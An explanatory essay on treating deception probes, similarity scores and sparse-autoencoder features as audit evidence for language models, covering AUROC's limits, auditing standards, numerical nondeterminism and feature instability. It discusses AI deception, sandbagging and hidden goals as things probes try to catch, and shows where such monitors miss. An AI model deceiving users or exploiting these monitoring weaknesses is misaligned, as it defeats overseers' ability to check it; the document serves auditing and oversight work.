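# Measurements of a model's internal representations as audit evidence: what must be reproducible, and what reproducibility cannot show

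## Internal metrics and audit evidence: the basic concepts

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which researchers who have the model's weights can save and calculate with. A representation-level metric is any number computed from these lists rather than from the model's answers. Researchers use such metrics to look for properties that the answers may not reveal, such as deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a plan for independent audits of the leading AI companies, would have auditors draw on model internals when they look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

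Suppose a developer tells an auditor that its model does not deceive its users. The developer's only evidence is that a deception probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, reached an AUROC of 0.97 on a set of test transcripts. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The developer is invented, but the figure is realistic. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) reported 0.979 for one of their probes in *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of deception by AI agents that carry out everyday tasks with software tools.

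### From activations to a score

The developer's engineers begin with a transcript. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Engineers who "record activations" usually save a copy of this vector after a chosen layer. A transcript of 2,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers yields 120,000 such vectors, each several thousand numbers long. Nobody uses all of them, so someone has to choose the layer and the tokens.

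Write h for one recorded activation. A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, as long as h, and a single number b. Its score is

score = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply each number in h by the matching weight and add up the products. With only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and b = −0.3 give 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The engineers then set a threshold. At a threshold of 0 the probe flags this activation as deceptive, and at 0.8 it does not. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score grows as h lies further along it.

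The weights usually come from logistic regression. Engineers collect activations from transcripts with known labels, convert each score s into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and let an algorithm adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe built by one cruder method. Its builders asked the model a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and obtained the direction by subtracting the activation at the answer "No" from the activation at the answer "Yes". The direction's sign is the opposite of what one would expect, and the builders determined it by experiment.

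A probe scores one activation at a time, but an auditor wants a verdict on a whole transcript, so the engineers also need a rule for combining scores. Zhang and colleagues scored the layer 27 activations for every token the assistant wrote and used the highest score for the transcript, so one suspicious token is enough to give a transcript a high score. Averaging over tokens would rank the same transcripts differently. The transcripts came from Gemini agents, but the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model with public weights, and probed its activations. Their probe therefore measures how one model processes text written by another. The developer in the running example is better placed because it probes the audited model itself.

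### What an AUROC of 0.97 leaves open

Once the engineers fix a threshold, two rates describe the probe's performance. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of deceptive transcripts that the probe flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, or at least lowers neither. AUROC removes the threshold from the picture: plot recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic"). The same quantity has a simpler reading. Draw one deceptive and one honest transcript at random. Then

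AUROC = P(deceptive scores higher) + ½ · P(tie).

So at 0.97 the probe ranks about 97 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

Using the probe requires choosing a threshold, and AUROC constrains performance at a strict threshold surprisingly little. If 30 of 1,000 honest transcripts, perhaps short stories in which a character lies, score above every deceptive transcript and the other 970 score below every deceptive one, then each deceptive transcript outranks 970 of the 1,000 honest ones and the AUROC is exactly 0.97. Yet a threshold that allows 1% false positives, or ten flagged honest transcripts, catches no deceptive transcripts. If the scores were arranged more favourably, a probe with the same AUROC could catch about 98% of deceptive transcripts at that false-positive rate.

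Published probes span much of this range. The probe with an AUROC of 0.979 is designed to detect falsification, an explicit claim contradicted by the record of the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 37 transcripts with falsification and 295 without. With the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 7 of the 37 (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all of them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a rebuild, on Llama 3.3 70B, of a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.963, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 86.7%, more than four times that of the falsification probe.

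That comparison is rough because the models and test data differ, and because Zhang and colleagues set the false-positive rate per turn of the conversation but counted recall per transcript. Agents in their benchmark took 16 turns on average. If false alarms occurred independently on 1% of turns, about 15% of honest transcripts of that length would contain at least one. The benchmark also had 37 positive cases, so each transcript changes recall by almost three percentage points.

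None of these figures depends on how common deception is in real use, but a monitoring team's workload does. If a team uses a probe with 86.7% recall and a 1% false-positive rate to screen 100,000 conversations, 10 of which are deceptive, it should expect eight or nine true detections and about a thousand false alarms.

AUROC also measures how well a probe separates the examples in its test set, not how often the model lies. A developer can assemble deceptive and honest transcripts for a model that lies daily or for one that lies only when coaxed, and report an AUROC of 0.97 in both cases.

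### Similarity scores and learned features

Probe scores are one of three families of metric that an auditor may encounter. Similarity scores are another. To compute one, an engineer feeds the same inputs to two models, or to one model before and after an update, and measures how alike their activations are. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. When the comparison tracks one model over time, people call the change drift. Similarity scores need no labels, but they don't test for any particular property, so a CKA of 0.99 between two versions of a model doesn't show whether either version deceives anyone.

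Learned features are found without labels. A researcher trains a second network, typically a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature. The researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is strongly active and names it, for example "flattery" or "hidden goal". An audit report might give the strength of one feature across many conversations, or list the features that became more active after an update. The name is the researcher's interpretation. Training the second network again with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices, may also produce a different set of features.

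### When a number counts as audit evidence

The 0.97 in the example comes from the party under audit. Financial auditors routinely handle such information and have a vocabulary for it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes the international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500. The version published by the Irish regulator, IAASA, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023), defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion. The auditor must obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the measure of its quantity, and appropriateness is the measure of its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability in supporting the conclusion.

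Higher risk calls for more evidence, and better evidence reduces the amount needed, but under the standard a larger quantity may not make up for poor quality. Steve Collings, who writes on auditing for accountants, goes further in *Exploring the relevance and reliability of evidence*, where he holds that unreliable evidence is never appropriate, however much of it the auditor gathers. If the labels on the developer's test transcripts are wrong, testing the probe on ten times as many transcripts labelled the same way adds more evidence without improving its quality.

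Relevance is the logical connection between the information and the point under test, and it can depend on which kind of error the auditor is looking for. IAASA gives the example of accounts payable, the sums a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the books overstate these debts can check the recorded ones. But recorded debts do not show which ones are missing, so an auditor who suspects an omission has to look at unpaid invoices and later payments. Similarly, an auditor can find a deception probe's false alarms by reading the transcripts it flagged, but has to read the ones it did not flag to find deception it missed.

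The reliability of information depends on where it comes from and how it was produced. When it comes from the audited company, the auditor must gather evidence that it is accurate and complete, and judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. In the example, accuracy means that the 0.97 came from the stated model and transcripts, and completeness means that the developer did not leave out test sets on which the probe did worse. An AUROC without recall at a stated threshold is not detailed enough to judge the probe as an alarm. The standard also generally ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly, though it allows exceptions. One way it lists to obtain evidence is reperformance, in which the auditor carries out a procedure that the company performed first. A slide showing the number is therefore weaker evidence than a rerun of the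 developer's script while the auditor watches, and a measurement that the auditor makes on transcripts the auditor chose is stronger than either.

Collings calls audit evidence "persuasive rather than conclusive", because no auditor tests everything. An audit aims for reasonable assurance, which means that the risk of a wrong opinion is acceptably low.

ISA 500 applies to audits of financial statements, so it does not cover a claim about deception. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance outside historical financial information, and it also uses "sufficiency" for the quantity of evidence and "appropriateness" for its quality. It distinguishes two strengths of conclusion. With reasonable assurance, practitioners state an opinion on the matter itself. With limited assurance, they do less work, accept a higher risk of error, and report only whether anything came to their attention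 that made them believe the information was materially misstated. The standard also distinguishes engagements in which another party does the measuring and the practitioner assesses the result from those in which the practitioner measures directly. An auditor who checks the developer's 0.97 is doing the first kind.

The IAASB is revising ISA 500. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board approved a draft in June 2026, issued it in early August and will take comments until December 15, 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. A consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, which today they need only consider, taking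 into account five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it, so the developer's slide would not yet count. The existing definitions stand until the new rules take effect, which would be for periods that begin about 18 months after final approval, or around the middle of 2029 on the present timetable.

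These are accounting standards, and they bind an auditor of AI systems only where a law, a regulator or a contract adopts them. Even for company accounts, they take effect through national bodies such as the AUASB, which adopts the international texts unless it finds compelling reasons not to. ISAE 3000 also presupposes that practitioners work under the accountants' code of ethics and within a firm's quality control, or under rules at least as demanding. The IAASB's own work on AI assurance is at an early stage. In June 2026 it discussed "AI and cybersecurity assurance" as one of several proposed additions to a catalogue of technology matters that it monitors. The standards' vocabulary is useful even where they have no legal force, and *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows from it when it grades audits by level of assurance, starting with "limited".

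### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Auditors use "reliability" to cover several properties that scientists distinguish. The result is repeatable if the developer's engineers get 0.97 again when they rerun the same script on the same model and transcripts. It is reproducible if the figure stays near 0.97 when something changes that ought not to matter, such as the seed for training the probe, the sample of transcripts of the same kind, the analyst or the laboratory. Validity, or construct validity, is the degree to which the score measures deception rather than something that accompanies it in the test set, such as a tense tone or a mention of money.

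Papers define these words differently, so an auditor has to check the definition every time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) uses "reproducibility" to mean getting the same figures from identical data and procedures, which is repeatability in the terms above. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of audits that check a model for unequal treatment of groups, counts non-reproducibility in six senses, all fixed before the first run. One is whether the gap between groups stays on the same side of a tolerance of 0.05, and another is whether the worst gap remains statistically significant. The study also counts individual people whose outcome flips between runs, since a group average can hold steady while individual outcomes change. Similarly, two runs of a deception probe could both score 0.97 but flag different transcripts.

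Repeatability is the easiest of the three to achieve, because an auditor can often get it by freezing the whole setup. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026), on automated audits of websites, notes that a frozen model, prompt and browser produce a repeatable audit but can miss the intended construct every time. Similarly, a probe that had learned to respond to a transcript's length instead of the intended construct would return the same score on every run. A measurement can therefore be repeatable without being valid, though validity does require some repeatability, since a score that varies at random cannot track anything.

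A metric's name can also mislead. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026) examined the records of one company's AI agent system and found labels that implied more than the fields recorded. For example, an attempt could be marked "completed" without anyone having verified that the user's goal was met. Similarly, the builders of a "deception probe" name it after the data they trained it on, and whether its score measures deception has to be tested.

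### The claims a metric may have to support

How much repeatability, reproducibility and validity an auditor needs depends on the claim. Developers may offer internal metrics in support of four sorts.

One kind of claim is about identity or change: that the model the auditor tested is the one users now reach, or that the latest update left it essentially the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors develop statistical "signatures" of models to confirm that the audited and deployed models match. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, is good evidence that two files are identical, but as *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* notes, it does not prove what anyone actually ran. Similarity and drift scores bear mainly on this kind of claim, which can be true of a model whatever its character.

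A claim of presence is a claim that the model has some property, such as a hidden objective or an internal signal that rises when the model misleads a user. An auditor can use the metric as a lead, by reading the transcripts where a probe score is high or a feature is active. A few well-documented cases may be enough to establish the claim, even if the probe misses many others.

The developer in the example claims that the model does not deceive its users, which covers every conversation, including those that nobody has examined. Absence is hard to establish in financial auditing too. Under ISA 500, asking knowledgeable people may reveal a misstatement, but inquiry alone ordinarily does not provide sufficient evidence that there is none. To support its claim with a probe, the developer has to show that the probe would detect the kinds of deception users might meet, that its engineers ran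 the probe over a fair sample of real use, and that the scores stayed below a threshold chosen in advance. The AUROC of 0.97 is relevant to the first of these, but the developer has so far offered no evidence for the other two.

The broadest claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Developers who make this claim in full write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. A probe result might support one step among dozens. The claim now covers more than the model, because the system also includes the operator's instructions, the filters around the model, the tools it can use and the people who watch it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against treating a correct finding about one component as a finding about the whole system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once someone connects it to tools and lets it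 work for hours. Strong controls may also keep the risk low even when a model has a tendency to deceive.

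## Measuring the same model twice: numerical and software variation

Suppose the auditor's first and easiest request is to load the same weights, run the same transcripts through the same probe, and get 0.97 again. No step is random, but the scores can still change slightly, and they can change more if the model has to generate the transcripts again.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every operation. Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart.

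*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the sum rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same answer for these numbers, though not for all numbers.

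Each activation depends on many sums with thousands of terms. A GPU splits each sum into parts and combines the partial results, and the software chooses the split based on the size of the input. That size depends on the batch, the group of requests the GPU processes together, so the same transcript may produce slightly different activations in a batch of 4 than in a batch of 16. *LLM-42* (2026) locates the effect in matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and the exchange of partial results between GPUs. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the order in which the terms are added.

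Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models give varying answers even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that this happens because batch size changes with the load on the servers, which depends on how many other people are sending requests.

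### From a rounding error to a different text

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) observes that evaluation scripts and regression tests commonly treat it as repeatable. That assumption fails when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but under another configuration "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers continued with different words, and they could keep differing because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. After the answers diverge, a probe applied to both runs scores activations from different texts.

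The same model often produces different text when only the number format or the software changes. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16 on the same hardware, and 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs across six models and three benchmarks. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, replaced one software package for computing attention with another, and the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts in three model families. When the same package was rerun, the text changed on under 1% of prompts.

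Numerical variation can change a benchmark score substantially when the benchmark is small and the answers are long. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

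### How far the probe's verdicts move

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured what these effects do to probes. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in FP32, BF16 and FP16, and recorded activations at four depths for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Some were logistic regressions, like the probe in the running example, and the others were small neural networks with one to three hidden layers. Each probe was trained on activations from batch size 4 in one format and tested on every other available combination of batch size and format.

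Changing the batch size in BF16 moved the activations at the prompt by about 1% in the two 8-billion-parameter models and 0.5% in Gemma. We calculated these percentages by dividing the length of the difference between the two activation vectors by the length of one of them. In FP16 the shift was about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. In FP32 the activations of Llama and Qwen were almost always bit-for-bit identical. The shifts had no consistent direction and grew little from layer to layer.

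A linear probe's score changes by w·(h′ − h) when the activation moves from h to h′, and the change cannot exceed the length of w times the length of the shift. The three-number activation in the earlier probe example had a score of 0.5. A 1% shift could change that score by at most about 0.017, too little to cross a threshold of 0 or 0.8.

Khatri's results at the prompt are consistent with this. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 tests, and in a comparison of individual verdicts, 0.076% changed, or about one in 1,300. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed. The rate was 0.15% where the two runs had produced the same tokens and 12.9% where the texts had diverged. The table shows which settings mattered.

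| Difference between the two runs | 20th token differs | Verdicts changed at the prompt | Verdicts changed at the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in FP32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in FP16 | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in BF16 | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| FP32 against FP16 | 4.7% | 0.012% | 0.72% |
| FP32 against BF16 | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% |
| BF16 against FP16 | 29.7% | 0.102% | 4.05% |

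Number format and token position mattered most, while layer depth and probe type made little difference. Nearly as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other (6,671 against 6,813 at the 20th token), so the summary figures barely changed. AUROC changed by at most 0.0005, and accuracy at the 20th token by 0.31 points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. Similarity scores changed more. In BF16, the median CKA between two runs of the same model at different batch sizes was at least 0.995 at the prompt but 0.64 at the 20th token.

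Khatri had to discard the runs from one configuration, Gemma in FP16, because the activations exceeded the largest number that FP16 can hold and the software stored "not a number" in their place. An auditor should check for such values before computing anything.

These rates are probably optimistic for a deception probe. Sentiment and spam are easy tasks, on which most examples lie far from the threshold. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they face harder cases and use strict thresholds. The batches were also small for a busy service, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The FP32 runs of Llama and Qwen needed a larger GPU than the other runs, so these models' comparisons between FP32 and the 16-bit formats also include a change of hardware.

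### Scoring a stored transcript

Khatri's two sets of results suggest measuring activations on a stored transcript rather than during generation. When a model generates text, each token it picks becomes input for the next step, so a rounding error can change what the model processes from then on. When it processes a stored transcript, the tokens are already fixed, and rounding can change only the activations. The prompt results describe this second case.

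Khatri therefore recommends passing generated text through the model again, under fixed settings, before applying the probe. The auditor should store the transcript as token IDs, because software may later split the same text into different tokens. The recomputed activations may still differ slightly from those the live system computed.

A stored transcript lets the auditor check how the probe scores that conversation, but an auditor who wants to know how often the model deceives people has to let it generate new ones. Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size removes one cause of divergence between runs. Running in FP32 also helps, but takes twice the memory of a 16-bit format. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32.

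### Refitting the probe

An auditor who retrains the developer's probe instead of using the saved one introduces further variation. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained probes on activations recorded while a model judged its own answer to a mathematics problem, to predict whether that answer was correct. When they repeated an otherwise identical fit of their neural-network probe, AUROC varied by about 0.002. They traced this to how a linear algebra library divides work among processor threads, which again changes the order of addition. Changing the random seed had a larger effect, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014.

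This variation is avoidable. Khatri retrained every probe on the same stored activations, with the same seed and PyTorch's deterministic settings, and reproduced every accuracy figure exactly. A difference of 0.002 would hardly affect an audit opinion, but it makes the third decimal of a reported AUROC meaningless.

Only about 47% of Gulati and Wunder's greedy outputs were identical byte for byte across runs, compared with over 99% in Verma's same-package reruns. The two studies used different models and software settings. Gulati and Wunder also allowed replies of up to 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, compared with a few hundred in Verma's test, and a longer reply has more chances to reach a near-tie. Whatever the cause, an auditor has to measure this rate on the system under audit rather than take it from another study.

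### The same AUROC with different verdicts

A small invented example shows how AUROC can hide changed verdicts. The developer has 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts and a threshold of 0. Three honest transcripts score above every deceptive one. Of the rest, 98 deceptive transcripts score well above the threshold and 95 honest ones well below it, and their scores do not change enough to matter. The remaining four lie close to the threshold:

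| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcript A | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Deceptive transcript B | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Honest transcript C | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Honest transcript D | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| AUROC, all 200 transcripts | 0.9699 | 0.9699 | 0.9696 |
| Recall | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 4% | 5% |

There are 10,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript. In run 1 the probe ranks 301 of them wrongly: 300 because of the three high-scoring honest transcripts, and one because C scores above B. Run 2 also has 301 wrong pairs, so its AUROC is identical. Its recall and false-positive rate are also the same, even though the verdicts on A, B, C and D have all changed. In run 3 the probe ranks all four pairs among these transcripts wrongly, but AUROC falls by only 0.0003.

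Gulati and Wunder prove a formula that explains why a high AUROC guarantees so little at a strict threshold. Suppose a team reviews a fixed share of answers, starting with the most suspicious, and p is the share of all answers that are wrong. The proportion of wrong answers it catches, averaged over every possible review share from 0 to 100%, equals

p/2 + (1 − p) · AUROC.

AUROC thus gives a review of 80% of answers as much weight as a review of 5%.

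### Three levels of reproducibility

Verma distinguishes three standards of reproducibility for repeated runs. Bitwise reproducibility requires identical tokens or bytes. Task-level reproducibility allows the wording to differ as long as the outcome stays within a tolerance set in advance. Statistical reproducibility requires totals and averages to agree within a stated interval over repeated runs. The classification is Verma's own. Verma assigns audits to the bitwise level, but that standard suits only some of an auditor's work.

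An auditor who reconstructs a particular incident, or checks that a file of scores came from the stated weights and transcripts, should try for an exact match. A match is strong evidence that the developer described the computation correctly, but a mismatch is ambiguous because a different batch size can cause one as easily as different weights can.

If the developer tested its probe on a research cluster and now runs it on production servers, the auditor needs to check reproducibility at the task level, meaning whether the probe still flags the same transcripts. This requires comparing verdicts one by one and counting changes in each direction. Verma did this for prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computation. Switching it on changed 46.9% of the texts Qwen3-8B generated for a set of mathematics problems. But average accuracy fell by only 0.10 percentage points, because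 about 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong and nearly as many went the other way.

A claim about how often the model deceives its users should be statistically reproducible. The auditor generates several large sets of new conversations and checks whether the rates of deception agree across sets. The text doesn't need to be identical, because the claim is about a rate.

### What to record for a rerun

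Developers cannot repeat a measurement if nobody wrote down how they made it. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, which found 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the software that ran the model. For a probe result, the record should contain:

- a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, and the version of the tokenizer
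- the exact prompts, including the template that formats them, and the stored transcripts as token numbers
- the number format, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch size
- the versions of the software, including the driver and the attention package, and whether prefix caching was on
- the layer and token positions of the activations
- the probe's weights, the averages and scales that standardised its inputs, the rule for combining token scores, and the threshold
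- the score and verdict for every transcript

If the model generated the transcripts, the record must also include the decoding settings and the random seed. Verma cautions that such a record makes differences traceable but does not guarantee an identical result.

The record must also match the data it describes. Gulati and Wunder's software will not extract activations unless it can reproduce the original prompt exactly, because a different template would shift the token positions without any visible error. It also stores a fingerprint of the source record with each row of activations. Gulati and Wunder added these checks after failures, including one in which an outdated file of model probabilities passed every check of versions and settings. They found it only by recomputing the values and comparing them record by record.

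## New seeds and new samples: do the same features and directions return?

A saved probe applied to stored transcripts gives the same scores every time, apart from rounding errors. But audit evidence can also depend on a feature or direction that the developer's engineers first had to find. For example, they might train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model, find a feature they name "hidden goal", and report that it was almost never active in 100,000 conversations. Before asking whether the name fits, the auditor should ask whether another SAE trained the same way would contain this feature.

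### Three kinds of rerun

The auditor can keep the model fixed and retrain the analysis tool with a new seed, or keep the tool and change the sample of texts from which it finds a direction or feature. The auditor can also retrain the model and repeat the whole analysis on the new one.

An auditor of one deployed model needs to retrain the tool and resample the data. People will use only this model, so it doesn't matter how a model trained from another seed would have turned out. Other seeds do matter if the developer claims that its training method produces models without hidden goals, because one model is a single draw from the models the method could produce. Five retrained models would still be weak evidence for that claim. If the method produced a hidden goal in 45% of runs, even an auditor who never missed one would find all five models clean about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

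### Matching features between two autoencoders

An SAE stores two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is on a given activation, and the decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. For an activation h, the SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

where z lists how active each feature is, ĥ is the reconstruction, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest entries. Training adjusts the weights until ĥ is close to h.

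The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so a researcher comparing two SAEs must first work out which features correspond. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is far above chance but also far from an exact match.

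Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour can give two features the same partner. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with B1 and 0.82 with B2, while A2 has 0.87 with B1 and 0 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are nearest to B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.69, compared with 0.91 for the other pairing.

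Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this algorithm to compare SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They matched the encoder and decoder vectors separately and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 32,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

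Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its partner in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. So an auditor can't conclude from a clear and accurate description that the feature would come back.

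The auditor should also check that the seeds differed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect the shared seed explains another group's success in matching features between layers.

### How often one feature returns

An overall share of 30% or 42% doesn't say whether the "hidden goal" feature belongs to the shared group. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate this for each feature. They train one reference SAE and N others with different seeds, and count the number X of those N that contain a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the one in question. The estimated probability that the feature reappears is

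p = X/N.

Across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test is easier, as it ignores the encoder vectors. The models and SAE sizes also differed.

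Few auditors will train 96 SAEs, and with only five reruns, a feature that returns every time could still have a true p as low as 0.55, by the same arithmetic as for the five retrained models. A few reruns therefore can't establish that a feature almost always returns, though they are enough to detect one that almost never does.

The formula also applies to claims that a feature is absent. If a feature turns up in 30% of SAEs, a single SAE has a 70% chance of missing it, and five SAEs have a 17% chance of all missing it (0.7⁵). An engineer who trains one SAE and finds no feature for hidden goals has learned little about whether the model represents hidden goals.

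Losing the unstable features usually does little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features and measured how much reconstruction and next-token prediction worsened. Deleting stable features did far more damage than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

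*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. This pattern is less reassuring for a safety audit than for a study of how the model works overall. A feature for something the model does once in ten thousand conversations would be rare and have little effect on average reconstruction, so an auditor looking for rare misconduct is more likely than most researchers to rely on features that do not return.

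Checking features for stability catches one kind of error that checking their descriptions misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score highly.

### One plane, several sets of axes

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well but learn different features. Sometimes this happens because different sets of features fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine a single set.

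Two SAEs can learn different directions from the same data and reconstruct it equally well, even in a flat plane. An SAE can only add its features, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point of a plane. Suppose one SAE learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Take a point at distance 1 from the centre, at an angle of 30 degrees. The first SAE represents it as 1.15 times its 0-degree direction plus 0.58 times its 120-degree direction. The second represents it as 1.15 times its 60-degree direction plus 0.58 times its 300-degree direction. Both reconstructions are exact and use two features with the same strengths. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, neither SAE is better overall, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces.

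The nearest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5 and no feature passes the 0.7 test. Yet both sets span exactly the same plane. If the data instead clustered along three particular directions, an SAE with those directions could describe most points with a single feature each, and training with different seeds would tend to produce the same directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 of them in general position and confined the other 20 to one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

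Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The subspace that best described the unstable features from one seed also described those from other seeds well. (A subspace is a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions.) But this subspace was large, with the unstable features spread over the equivalent of roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. They say their evidence supports one mechanism and does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

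### What improves the match

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that training on more data reduces some of the instability, so non-identifiability can't explain all of it. They trained SAEs on samples of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sample sizes, so an auditor can't assume that an SAE contains the same features as one trained on more data just because it performs as well.

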